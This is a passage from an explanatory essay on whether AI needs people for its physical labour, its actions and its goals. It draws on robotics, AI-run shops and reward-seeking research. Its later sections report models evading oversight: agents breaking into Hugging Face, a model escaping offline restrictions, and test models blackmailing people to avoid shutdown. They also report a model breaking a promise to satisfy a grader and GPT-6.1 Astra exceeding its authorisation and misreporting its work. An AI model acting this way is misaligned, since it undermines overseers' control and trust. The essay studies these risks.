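Binder and Lee can both be right, because Binder is asking about growth and Lee about independence. An economy in which people do 1% of the work could become enormous, but it might stop within days if they all died and nobody was left to clear a blocked machine. An AI considering whether to cause human extinction could therefore have more reason to care about the work that still needs people than about all the work already automated.

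### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, and Lee seems to agree. Nobody has made a careful count, and the number depends on whether it includes the farmers, doctors and others who look after the workers. If the total were 50 million, that would be about 0.6% of humanity, so AI could in principle keep running if nearly everyone else died, as long as those 50 million survived and kept working.

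Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly the number of people AI needs will fall. Cotra thinks that AI might one day manage with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee does not think so, because the remaining tasks would be scattered around the world. If AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. His other examples include logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling through tight spaces to connect cables. He thinks AI could need millions or even hundreds of millions of people.

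If AI depended on 20,000 mines, factories, ports and power stations, and each needed one person present at all hours, it would need about 100,000 people, because filling one post around the clock takes about five. The number of sites is invented, but the example suggests that Lee is right to doubt a figure in the thousands. It also shows that AI could need far fewer than tens of millions of people and still not be self-sufficient.

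Lee expects AI to be able to run a whole society, with people doing the physical work, at least a decade before robots can affordably do everything people do. Cotra thinks such intermediate stages may matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency. Once AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, those who had been coerced or had chosen to help it might be enough.

### The industrial explosion

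Robots that can build robots could multiply quickly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a loop in which robot factories make more and better robot factories. The loop would begin after AI has taken over most intellectual work. AI would first make human workers more productive, perhaps raising physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and very small machines might eventually replace the robots.

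Forethought, a research organisation, estimates the initial speed in two ways. One uses 2022 figures for US manufacturers, which produced goods worth about half as much as their physical capital that year. If all that output had been new factories and machines, the capital would have doubled in roughly two years. Round-the-clock operation and better management by AI would shorten this to about a year or less.

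The other estimate starts with a worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories take time and money to build, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it again to about one year. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, while the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

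Growth could then accelerate as experience made robots cheaper. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and gives three as a middle case. Three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The total time approaches a limit:

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years.

Taken literally, this means an infinite number of robots within six years, so something must stop the process before then. Forethought calculates that 5% of the solar energy reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots. Limits on mining or power transmission, or government action, would probably slow production long before it reached that number.

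Binder uses much more detailed data, the US government's 2017 record of what each of 402 industries bought from the others. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the labour, that technology otherwise does not improve, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If half the output went to people instead, output would double every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because few automated factories exist, and electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

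These estimates do not resolve Lee's doubts, because they assume robots that can already do the work. The forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate in his model, so robots could wear out several times faster than he assumes without slowing growth much. But a robot that lasts a week costs about 260 times as much per year of work as one that lasts five years, so Lee's worst case would still be a serious obstacle.

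### Factories that copy themselves

Engineers have long studied how much of itself a self-copying factory would have to make. In 1980 a NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. The original would weigh about 100 tonnes and take about a year to make a copy. Closure is the study's term for how far a factory can meet its own needs. A factory with full closure needs nothing from outside, while one with partial closure has to import the parts that are hardest to make.

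Suppose such a factory could make 96% of its own mass, so that each copy needed 4 tonnes of imports. If the number of factories doubled every year for ten years, there would be 1,023 new ones, which would have needed about 4,100 tonnes of imports, half of it in the last year. If only 40 tonnes arrived each year, the factories could make only ten copies a year in total, however many factories there were. Growth would be steady instead of exponential, and it would stop if the imports stopped.

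A factory has to make every one of its parts to grow indefinitely without help. The percentage it can make by weight is a misleading measure of how close it is, since the last few per cent may be computer chips and precision bearings, which are light but very hard to make. They would also be easy to stockpile because they are light, so an AI with a large store of them might keep expanding for some time after people had gone.

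Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself, Hindustan Times reported. But assembling a robot from delivered parts is only the last step in making one. In Forethought's account, a whole network of mines, power stations and factories would multiply, rather than any single robot copying itself.

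Energy may also limit how fast the network can double. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong objected that a factory powered by solar panels could not double as fast as Forethought suggests, because making the panels takes energy too. Today's panels typically take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, which rules out doubling in days with current technology. Simpler equipment might help. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) reports that Binder has designed a minimal solar power system that robots could double in weeks.

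### Biological and microscopic machines

Cotra does not think AI would need humanoid robots to replace people. A superintelligence in a data centre could direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines AI eventually running inside something like bacteria, made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen and able to reproduce within hours.

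Living things show that fast copying is possible. Populations of some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. But bacteria cannot do industrial work such as repairing a power station. Forethought points out that small machines could replace industry only if they could build larger and more complex ones, following instructions that were either built in or sent by AI.

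Estimates of when AI could design such machines are little more than guesses. Cotra wrote that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, within a year or two. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to make a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

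Epoch AI thinks AI could plausibly surpass human experts soon after it automates AI research, but finds that almost nobody has estimated how hard the resulting technologies would be to build. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimating how long they would need to build it. Such estimates sometimes succeed. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. If a billion AIs as good as human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, smarter AIs could too.

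Self-copying microbes are less likely than ordinary automation to be the first replacement for the people AI needs, because nobody has a working design. If they did come first, it would matter a great deal. People who think AI's dependence on humans keeps people safe expect that AI would need huge, noticeable factories to become independent, but a laboratory that made self-copying microbes might attract no attention.

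### What would change their minds

Cotra would like to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how fast companies are making humanoids. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She also wants someone to map every step of making and powering AI and track how many people each one needs. If the number did not fall, she would conclude that progress was slower than she had thought.

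Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and above all what they cost to buy and repair. If their numbers rose rapidly, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra thinks the humanoid shape matters less, since specialised machines could also take over the work.

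The growth in 2026 is the kind of change that Lee said would change his view, but sales of robots for shows and research are weak evidence about whether robots can replace workers. Repeat orders from factories would be better evidence, as would published figures on breakdowns and repair costs. Agility, which listed its shares in November 2026, may provide some of this evidence. Black expects the company's quarterly reports to cover demand, mechanical problems and how its robots perform compared with people.

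## How an AI without a body can act on the world

Capable robots may still be years away, and many people conclude that AI can do little physical harm until then. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* puts the objection as a question: "How could they possibly take over the world if they're just chatbots?" A program in a data centre cannot lift a box. If everyone ignored its output and no machine responded to it, its only physical effect would be to use electricity.

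Generals and heads of government do almost none of the physical work they cause. They send messages that other people act on. An AI's messages can have physical effects too. People may follow its advice, or it may pay or persuade them to do a job. It may also send commands to software that runs equipment, or steer a machine by remote control.

### Advice that people follow

Advice requires the least access, since the AI only needs someone to read it, and good advice can lead people to hand over control. In 2016 staff at Google's data centres began following a DeepMind system's recommendations on how to set their cooling equipment, and cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Two years later, partly because carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort, Google let the system adjust the equipment itself, with staff ready to take over.

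Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much advice can help with physical tasks. Anthropic randomly divided eight researchers, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team took about half as long, and only that team made substantial progress towards getting the robot to fetch the ball by itself. With so few people, some of the difference may have come from who was on which team.

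An AI that can only advise people can't make them obey, and often can't tell whether they followed its advice correctly. A dangerous plan would also need someone who was willing to carry it out, or who didn't see what it was for.

### Shops with an AI manager

An AI with money can act without waiting for someone to ask its advice. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI in real businesses, have let models run several small shops with people doing the physical work.

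The earliest trial was in Anthropic's own offices, where an AI shopkeeper called Claudius sold snacks and custom goods. Anthropic reported that the first version found suppliers quickly but lost money, and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second version with newer models, better records and a fixed procedure for quoting prices. The business then rarely lost money in a week, and it spread to New York and London. But Claudius had to ask a person before every purchase, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

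People also had to correct Claudius's decisions. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, more freedom. It rented a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card to run it (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It did all this through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). The shop was ready for opening day, but Luna had not scheduled anyone to work (SFist, 2026).

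In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the company reviewed the recommendation before acting on it, and they could have refused because Andon Labs is the legal employer.

By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One clerk described Luna as a "decent manager" but sometimes ignored its requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the sales floor empty. Luna also mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked the clerk to pick it up.

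Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where it used an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Mona advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026). Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. One barista was happy with the pay but complained that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night and regularly asked staff to pay for purchases themselves, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that within weeks of opening, the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

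These trials answer the simplest form of the objection, because a program with an email account, a phone line and a bank card got shelves filled and coffee served. Its mistakes were often expensive or silly, but they are a poor guide to what the best agents can do, since Anthropic has released stronger models than the one behind Luna.

The trials also show how much such an agent relies on its staff for judgement as well as physical work. The baristas, for example, knew what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven. Employees who know enough to correct an AI manager's mistakes may also notice when its instructions are dangerous.

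Andon Labs signed the leases and employed the staff. An AI acting against people's wishes, without a cooperative company behind it, would also need someone else to do that, or would have to deceive people about who was doing it. But access to ordinary services is getting easier. In September Andon Labs announced a service that gives agents email, phone, banking and a web browser so that they can run any organisation, initially for customers on a waiting list.

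### Hiring strangers for single jobs

An AI can also hire people one task at a time. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 got a hired online worker to help with a step it could not do itself. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began offering such help as a service. On the site, an agent can search for people by skill and location, post a task, check proof that it was done and release payment. Early offers included collecting a parcel and, for $100, holding up a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*.

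Far more people have signed up for RentAHuman than there are jobs. Soon after its launch, the site claimed to have more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active AI agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. By late February it reported 539,000 workers, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings. In December, the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

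At least 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, although a person may have been directing the software. The median price was $25 per worker. At that price, a budget like Luna's would pay for 4,000 jobs.

It is much less clear how many jobs people have done. Of the 37 listings marked as completed in February, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a small job following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but never received an acceptance or any money.

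*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the market again at the end of May and found 779 listings that asked for real work. Posters had already cancelled 404 of these. Only 72 listings were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, and those came from 20 account names. Such labels are unreliable, since in February all 99 listings posted through software channels were labelled "human". Two rival sites were almost empty. Plenty of people are willing to work for an AI, but there is little evidence yet that AIs are hiring many of them.

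About half of the listings in May required someone to act in the physical world. Requesters could not watch the work, so 37% of listings asked for a photo and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. An AI that hires strangers can't watch them work either, and a worker can send an old photo or stage a new one.

An AI agent can act physically by hiring people, but a hired person can ask questions, do the job badly or call the police. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that hiring people gives an agent "all the physical capabilities a human actor has access to". The danger is greater when each job looks harmless by itself. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see only the description of their task, not its purpose.

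Hiring strangers for $25 errands is also different from recruiting committed allies. People who think that human-level AI could defeat humanity expect it to win such allies through promises, threats or deception. Human leaders have recruited followers they never met, so lacking a body would not rule this out. But neither the shops nor the hiring sites tested whether an AI could do it.

### Software that runs equipment

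An AI does not need anyone on site if software already controls the equipment. Computers open valves, set pump speeds and switch power lines on and off. An AI can use these computers if it has permission or can break in, and GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a well-protected simulated network suggests that some models could break in.

An attack on Ukraine in December 2015 shows what attackers can do with this kind of access. Human hackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within hours by reconnecting the lines by hand.

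Commands can only do what the equipment allows. Software can disconnect a substation but can't replace a burnt-out transformer, and some machines have mechanical safety devices, such as valves that open under too much pressure, which no command can override. Stopping or damaging an industrial system remotely is therefore easier than keeping it running for years. This makes remote control much more useful to an attacker who wants disruption than to an AI that needs the same power grid to stay on.

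### Language models that steer robots

A robot under remote control can do more than fixed equipment, but the AI has to understand the robot's surroundings. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, tested this with a small wheeled robot similar to a robot vacuum cleaner. Language models received photos and a map and chose commands such as driving a certain distance or turning. Their overall task was to deliver butter, which meant finding some packages, working out which one held the butter, noticing if the recipient had moved, and waiting until someone had taken the delivery.

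Each model tried each of six tasks five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. Three people who steered the same robot from a web page, without knowing the layout of the building, averaged 95%. The robot's body was therefore good enough for the tasks, and the models were the weak part. This fits Cotra's view that poor control holds robots back.

No model detected that the recipient had moved. One announced its delivery and went back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. In another case, a model tried to warn people about some stairs, moved closer to photograph the stairs and drove the robot over the edge.

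Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at some of this work. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the robot-dog tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the total times were:

| Who did the tasks | Total time |
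|---|---|
| People without Claude, August 2025 | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Within a year, Claude went from advising people to doing much of the work without them.

However, the tasks were mostly about connecting sensors and writing programs, which is what language models do best. Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough. People using a handheld controller had fetched the ball after some practice, by watching where it rolled and correcting their next move. The programs the human teams wrote to fetch the ball also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked.

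### On a server, at the controls or inside the robot

What an AI can do with machines, and how people could stop it, depends partly on where the AI runs.

| Where the AI runs | What it can do physically | What it needs | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a server, with no machines | Only what people do for it | Electricity, chips and willing helpers | Ignore it or shut down the data centre |
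| On a server, controlling many machines | Act in many places at once | A data centre, communication links and machines in good repair | Cut the links, shut down the data centre or disable the machines |
| Inside a robot | Act in one place, even without a link | A small computer, charging and spare parts | Disable the robot or stop it from recharging |

A remote controller always acts on slightly old information. If a machine moves at speed v and the delay is t, it travels

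d = v × t

before it can respond to what its camera saw. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a controller 5,000 kilometres away takes at least 0.05 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres in that time. Through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up, the round trip takes about half a second, and the car moves 13 metres. Such delays are one reason why the US Air Force long used a second crew near the runway to land drones that pilots flew by satellite from another continent.

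The time an AI spends thinking can matter more than its distance from the machine it controls. In the Butter-Bench records, commands were sometimes six to ten seconds apart. A car at 100 km/h travels 167 metres in six seconds. A large model on a distant server therefore can't drive a car directly, but it can choose the destination and leave the steering to faster software on board. NASA's Mars rovers work in a similar way, because a radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach them.

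Radio links can also fail completely. In Ukraine, both armies jam the signals that control drones, and both have responded in two ways. Some drones are controlled through a long optical fibre that trails behind them. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, but it limits the drone's range and may snag or break. Other drones carry software that can follow a target over the last stretch without a pilot. Jamming gives armies a reason to move decisions from a pilot to a computer inside the weapon.

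That computer has to be small. If a humanoid robot's battery holds 2 kilowatt-hours, a 10-kilowatt server with eight leading AI chips would drain it in

2 / 10 = 0.2 hours,

or 12 minutes, even if the robot never moved and could somehow carry the server. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed for robots, uses at most 130 watts, but it has only 128 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need about eight times as much.

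Robot makers therefore use smaller models. Sharrock and colleagues report that the company Figure used one with 7 billion weights to plan its robots' actions, partly because it responds faster. That was enough to unload a dishwasher. But a small model reasons less well than a large one, so an AI that moved from a data centre into a robot would lose much of its ability. This disadvantage should shrink as small models become more capable, though large models will keep improving too.

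A robot can open a door when no person or network is available, but it needs a charger every few hours and its joints wear out, so whoever controls the charger and spare parts has some power over it. Andon Labs tried to use this dependence to put pressure on the model controlling the butter robot. While the battery was running low, researchers convinced the model that the charger was broken and offered to repair it in exchange for confidential information from an employee's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential.

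A remote controller running a thousand robots can use the images from all their cameras and send every robot to one place, but they all stop if it shuts down. Robots that each run their own AI would keep working without it, and people would have to find and disable them one by one. But each robot would have less information, and to coordinate they would still need radio links, which people can jam.

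Fleets often combine the two. Waymo's taxis drive themselves but send requests for guidance to remote staff in unusual situations. When a blackout in San Francisco turned off traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that some waited in the middle of the road for answers. The fleet still depended on a few people in an emergency.

The most powerful machines an AI could control belong to armies. If governments connected an AI to these machines in order to react faster than their rivals, it could do enormous harm without having a body or needing to build or steal the machines. But ground crews load, refuel and repair military drones, so an AI that lost their cooperation might be able to attack for days and still be unable to fight a long war.

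### Does intelligence itself need a body?

Some people argue, more fundamentally, that an AI without a body could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. People learn what "heavy" and "fragile" mean by lifting and dropping things. On this view, a system that has only read about such things can repeat the words without understanding them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1970s that human skill depends on having a body, and Brooks argued around 1990 that researchers should develop intelligence in robots that sense and act in the real world. The Decoder notes that some researchers still think advanced AI will have to learn through a body.

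In 1950 Alan Turing described two ways to start developing intelligent machines, either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English. He was unsure which was better and thought researchers should try both.

AI systems have done far more abstract work without bodies than the objection implies they could. Without a body, Claude made the technical advances behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest test network. If the objection is that expert intellectual work requires a body, these examples show that it is false.

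A more modest claim is that a mind needs bodily experience to develop common sense about the physical world. The eggs, the coaster and the stairs all fit this claim. So does the success of the people who steered the butter robot, since they had spent their lives moving around buildings.

But Butter-Bench showed no sign that training a model for work with robots helps a great deal, as it should if physical experience were essential. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has such training, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, compared with 12 of 30 for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the difference could be chance. Ilie and colleagues also write that Claude's progress with the robot dog came from general improvements and not from an effort to teach it robotics. Models may pick up some physical common sense from text and pictures made by people, who do have bodies.

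The claim still applies mostly to skilled physical work. An AI that misjudges stairs and ovens would find it hard to run mines and factories without people, so a lack of bodily experience could delay its self-sufficiency. That lack would be much less of an obstacle to hacking, giving orders or designing a weapon for someone else to build.

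## Whether AI depends on people for its goals

An AI that could hire workers, command robots or break into a power grid would still need a reason to do so. Some people find it reassuring that AI gets its reasons from people. This could mean that AI acts only on goals people state, that its goals come from training that people design, or that it would always need people to give it a purpose, new data or something interesting to think about.

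If AI acted only on stated goals, it would turn against people only if somebody told it to. If its goals come from training, whether those goals are safe depends on how well the training works. If AI needed people to give it purpose or novelty, it would have a reason to keep some of them alive, whatever its other goals.

### Aims that nobody stated

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill. They couldn't solve a problem directly and apparently hoped to find an answer key there, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. During AISI's safety tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent a malicious update to a real open-source project, whose owner spotted and rejected it. In September, an OpenAI model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitor flagged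 this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Nobody asked for any of these actions, so AI does not act only on goals that people state. But in many such cases developers had switched off the usual safeguards, and the Hugging Face agents still seem to have been trying to complete their assignment. It could still be true that AI chooses its own methods and intermediate aims, but always to complete a task that people gave it. How reassuring that would be depends on whether innocent tasks can lead to dangerous intermediate aims.

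### Why a clever AI might not want power

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argues that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." People, he says, try to dominate rivals and gather resources because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. An AI has no such history, so it need not have an urge to dominate, however intelligent it becomes.

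Pinker also rejects stories in which an AI takes an order too literally and, for example, floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls them self-refuting because the engineers would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and the AI would have to be a genius that could not work out what people meant.

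Grace also doubts that advanced AI has to pursue goals in a dangerous way. A system can reliably produce a result without looking for every possible way to bring it about. She imagines a robot that keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of simple rules about where to move in each situation. It wouldn't try to earn money to buy a better robot. Businesses might prefer systems like this, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI managing a supermarket chain could make plans and forecasts as a human manager does, without trying to control the world.

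Grace wrote this in 2022, when the best-known systems turned a request into text or a picture. Companies have since built agents that work towards a result for hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a strange new route to their objective, which her tidying robot would never do. Still, they seem to have been aiming only for a good result on a test, which is very different from trying to control everything.

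Pinker is right that intelligence alone does not create a wish to dominate. But an AI without that wish could still seek power, because power is useful for many other goals.

### How a harmless task can give a reason to keep running

Suppose that a library has an AI answer readers' questions for a year, and that the AI's only goal is to answer as many as it can. It expects 10,000 questions, spread evenly over the year. If there is a 20% chance that staff will switch it off halfway through, it can expect to answer

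0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 9,000.

Making sure nobody switched the AI off would add 1,000 answers, so it would have a reason to stay in operation even though it didn't fear death or dislike librarians. Staying in operation would be an instrumental goal, one the AI pursued only because it helped with another goal. Getting money and extra computers could be others.

In this example the reason is easy to remove. It disappears if the AI's goal is for readers to get answers, no matter who gives them, and a replacement would answer equally well. It may also be too weak to matter if the AI cares about obeying the staff or expects resistance to fail.

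Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI that proves theorems and could use money to hire assistants or rent computers. They also review objections. One is that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure the improved version would keep its goals. Another is that even if power helps with most possible goals, it may not help with the ones real AIs get, since those will not be picked at random.

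Some models already cite their own survival when they misbehave in tests. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes scenarios in which an agent receives information that people are about to shut it down and can use blackmail or steal data to prevent it. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, behaved harmfully 54% of the time on average. Researchers built these scenarios to elicit harmful behaviour, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday use.

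The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out when such reasoning would become dangerous. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on systems with three properties:

- advanced ability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion
- planning, which means making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using a model of how the world works
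- strategic awareness, which means that this model represents fairly accurately what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

A chess program plans, but its plans don't account for the fact that people could unplug it. A system with all three properties could recognize that power would help it, work out how to get power and have a fair chance of succeeding. It would still need objectives that conflicted with what people want. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to stop anyone from cleaning it up. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

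By late 2026, the best models partly fit this description. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in AISI's test shows that it is advanced at hacking and can carry out a long plan. There is less evidence of strategic awareness, and most of it concerns how models think about the programs that score their work.

### Training can produce goals that nobody chose

Developers design the training, choose the tasks and decide what to reward, so AI gets its goals partly from people. But developers don't write goals into a model directly. Training strengthens whatever earned a high score, which may differ from what the developers intended.

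Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, developers can reward the wrong thing. One system that earned points in a boat-racing game steered in circles, collecting points indefinitely, instead of trying to win the race. Second, a system can learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. Another system learned to collect apples and avoid monsters, and shields were useful for this. When researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, though it no longer needed them.

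Language models have a more general shortcut. During training, an automated program called a grader scores their answers, and a model can work out what the grader rewards. A model that always aims for a high score looks just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader scores answers the way the developers would.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of programming and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote programs. If R is how often a copy used the first style, the difference

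R(grader prefers it, users do not) − R(users prefer it, grader does not)

is positive when the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an imaginary European law.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. Little changed across versions when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the law.

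Another test was about honesty instead of programming style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
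| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. In one run, the late version wrote in its reasoning that leadership wanted honesty, then chose what the grader would reward. This weakens Pinker's second argument, because the model understood what people wanted and did something else. Testing is also less reassuring than he assumes if a model behaves well mainly because it expects a high score for doing so.

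The results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and none of these versions had received safety training. They also don't show why the model sided with the grader. It might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

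### Why unintended traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The basic idea resembles natural selection. A model attempts each task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, sorts attempts into those that seek reward and those that do not. In the simplest version of such a model, if p₀ is the share of attempts with a trait at the start and p the share after t steps, then

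p / (1 − p) = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] × e^(kst),

where s is how much more reward attempts with the trait earn on average, and k depends on how strongly each step changes the model. Suppose that a trait starts in 1% of attempts and that its odds double every 100 steps. It appears in 24% of attempts after 500 steps and in 91% after 1,000. A rare trait with a small advantage can therefore take over, whether or not the developers wanted it.

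Training can strengthen a trait even if the trait doesn't cause the higher score. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked patterns of activity inside it. A pattern's correlation with reward at the start helped predict whether it would become stronger or weaker, but not by how much.

Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. For example, guessing what the grader will reward can help on almost any task, while a trick for fooling one kind of programming test helps only on that test. If the prediction is right, the variety that makes models broadly useful may also encourage them to seek reward. The framework explains how traits spread, but it does not predict which traits a particular company's training will favour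 or show that seeking reward leads to seeking power.

Developers can use the same mathematics to remove traits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model's developers could predict a behaviour's change from its frequency before reinforcement learning and the reward it brought. They used the predictions to suppress needless formatting and answers that followed a template. A hidden motive would be much harder to measure than these habits, which are easy to see.

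### What OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave wrong accounts of what it had done. Mint reported that it was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

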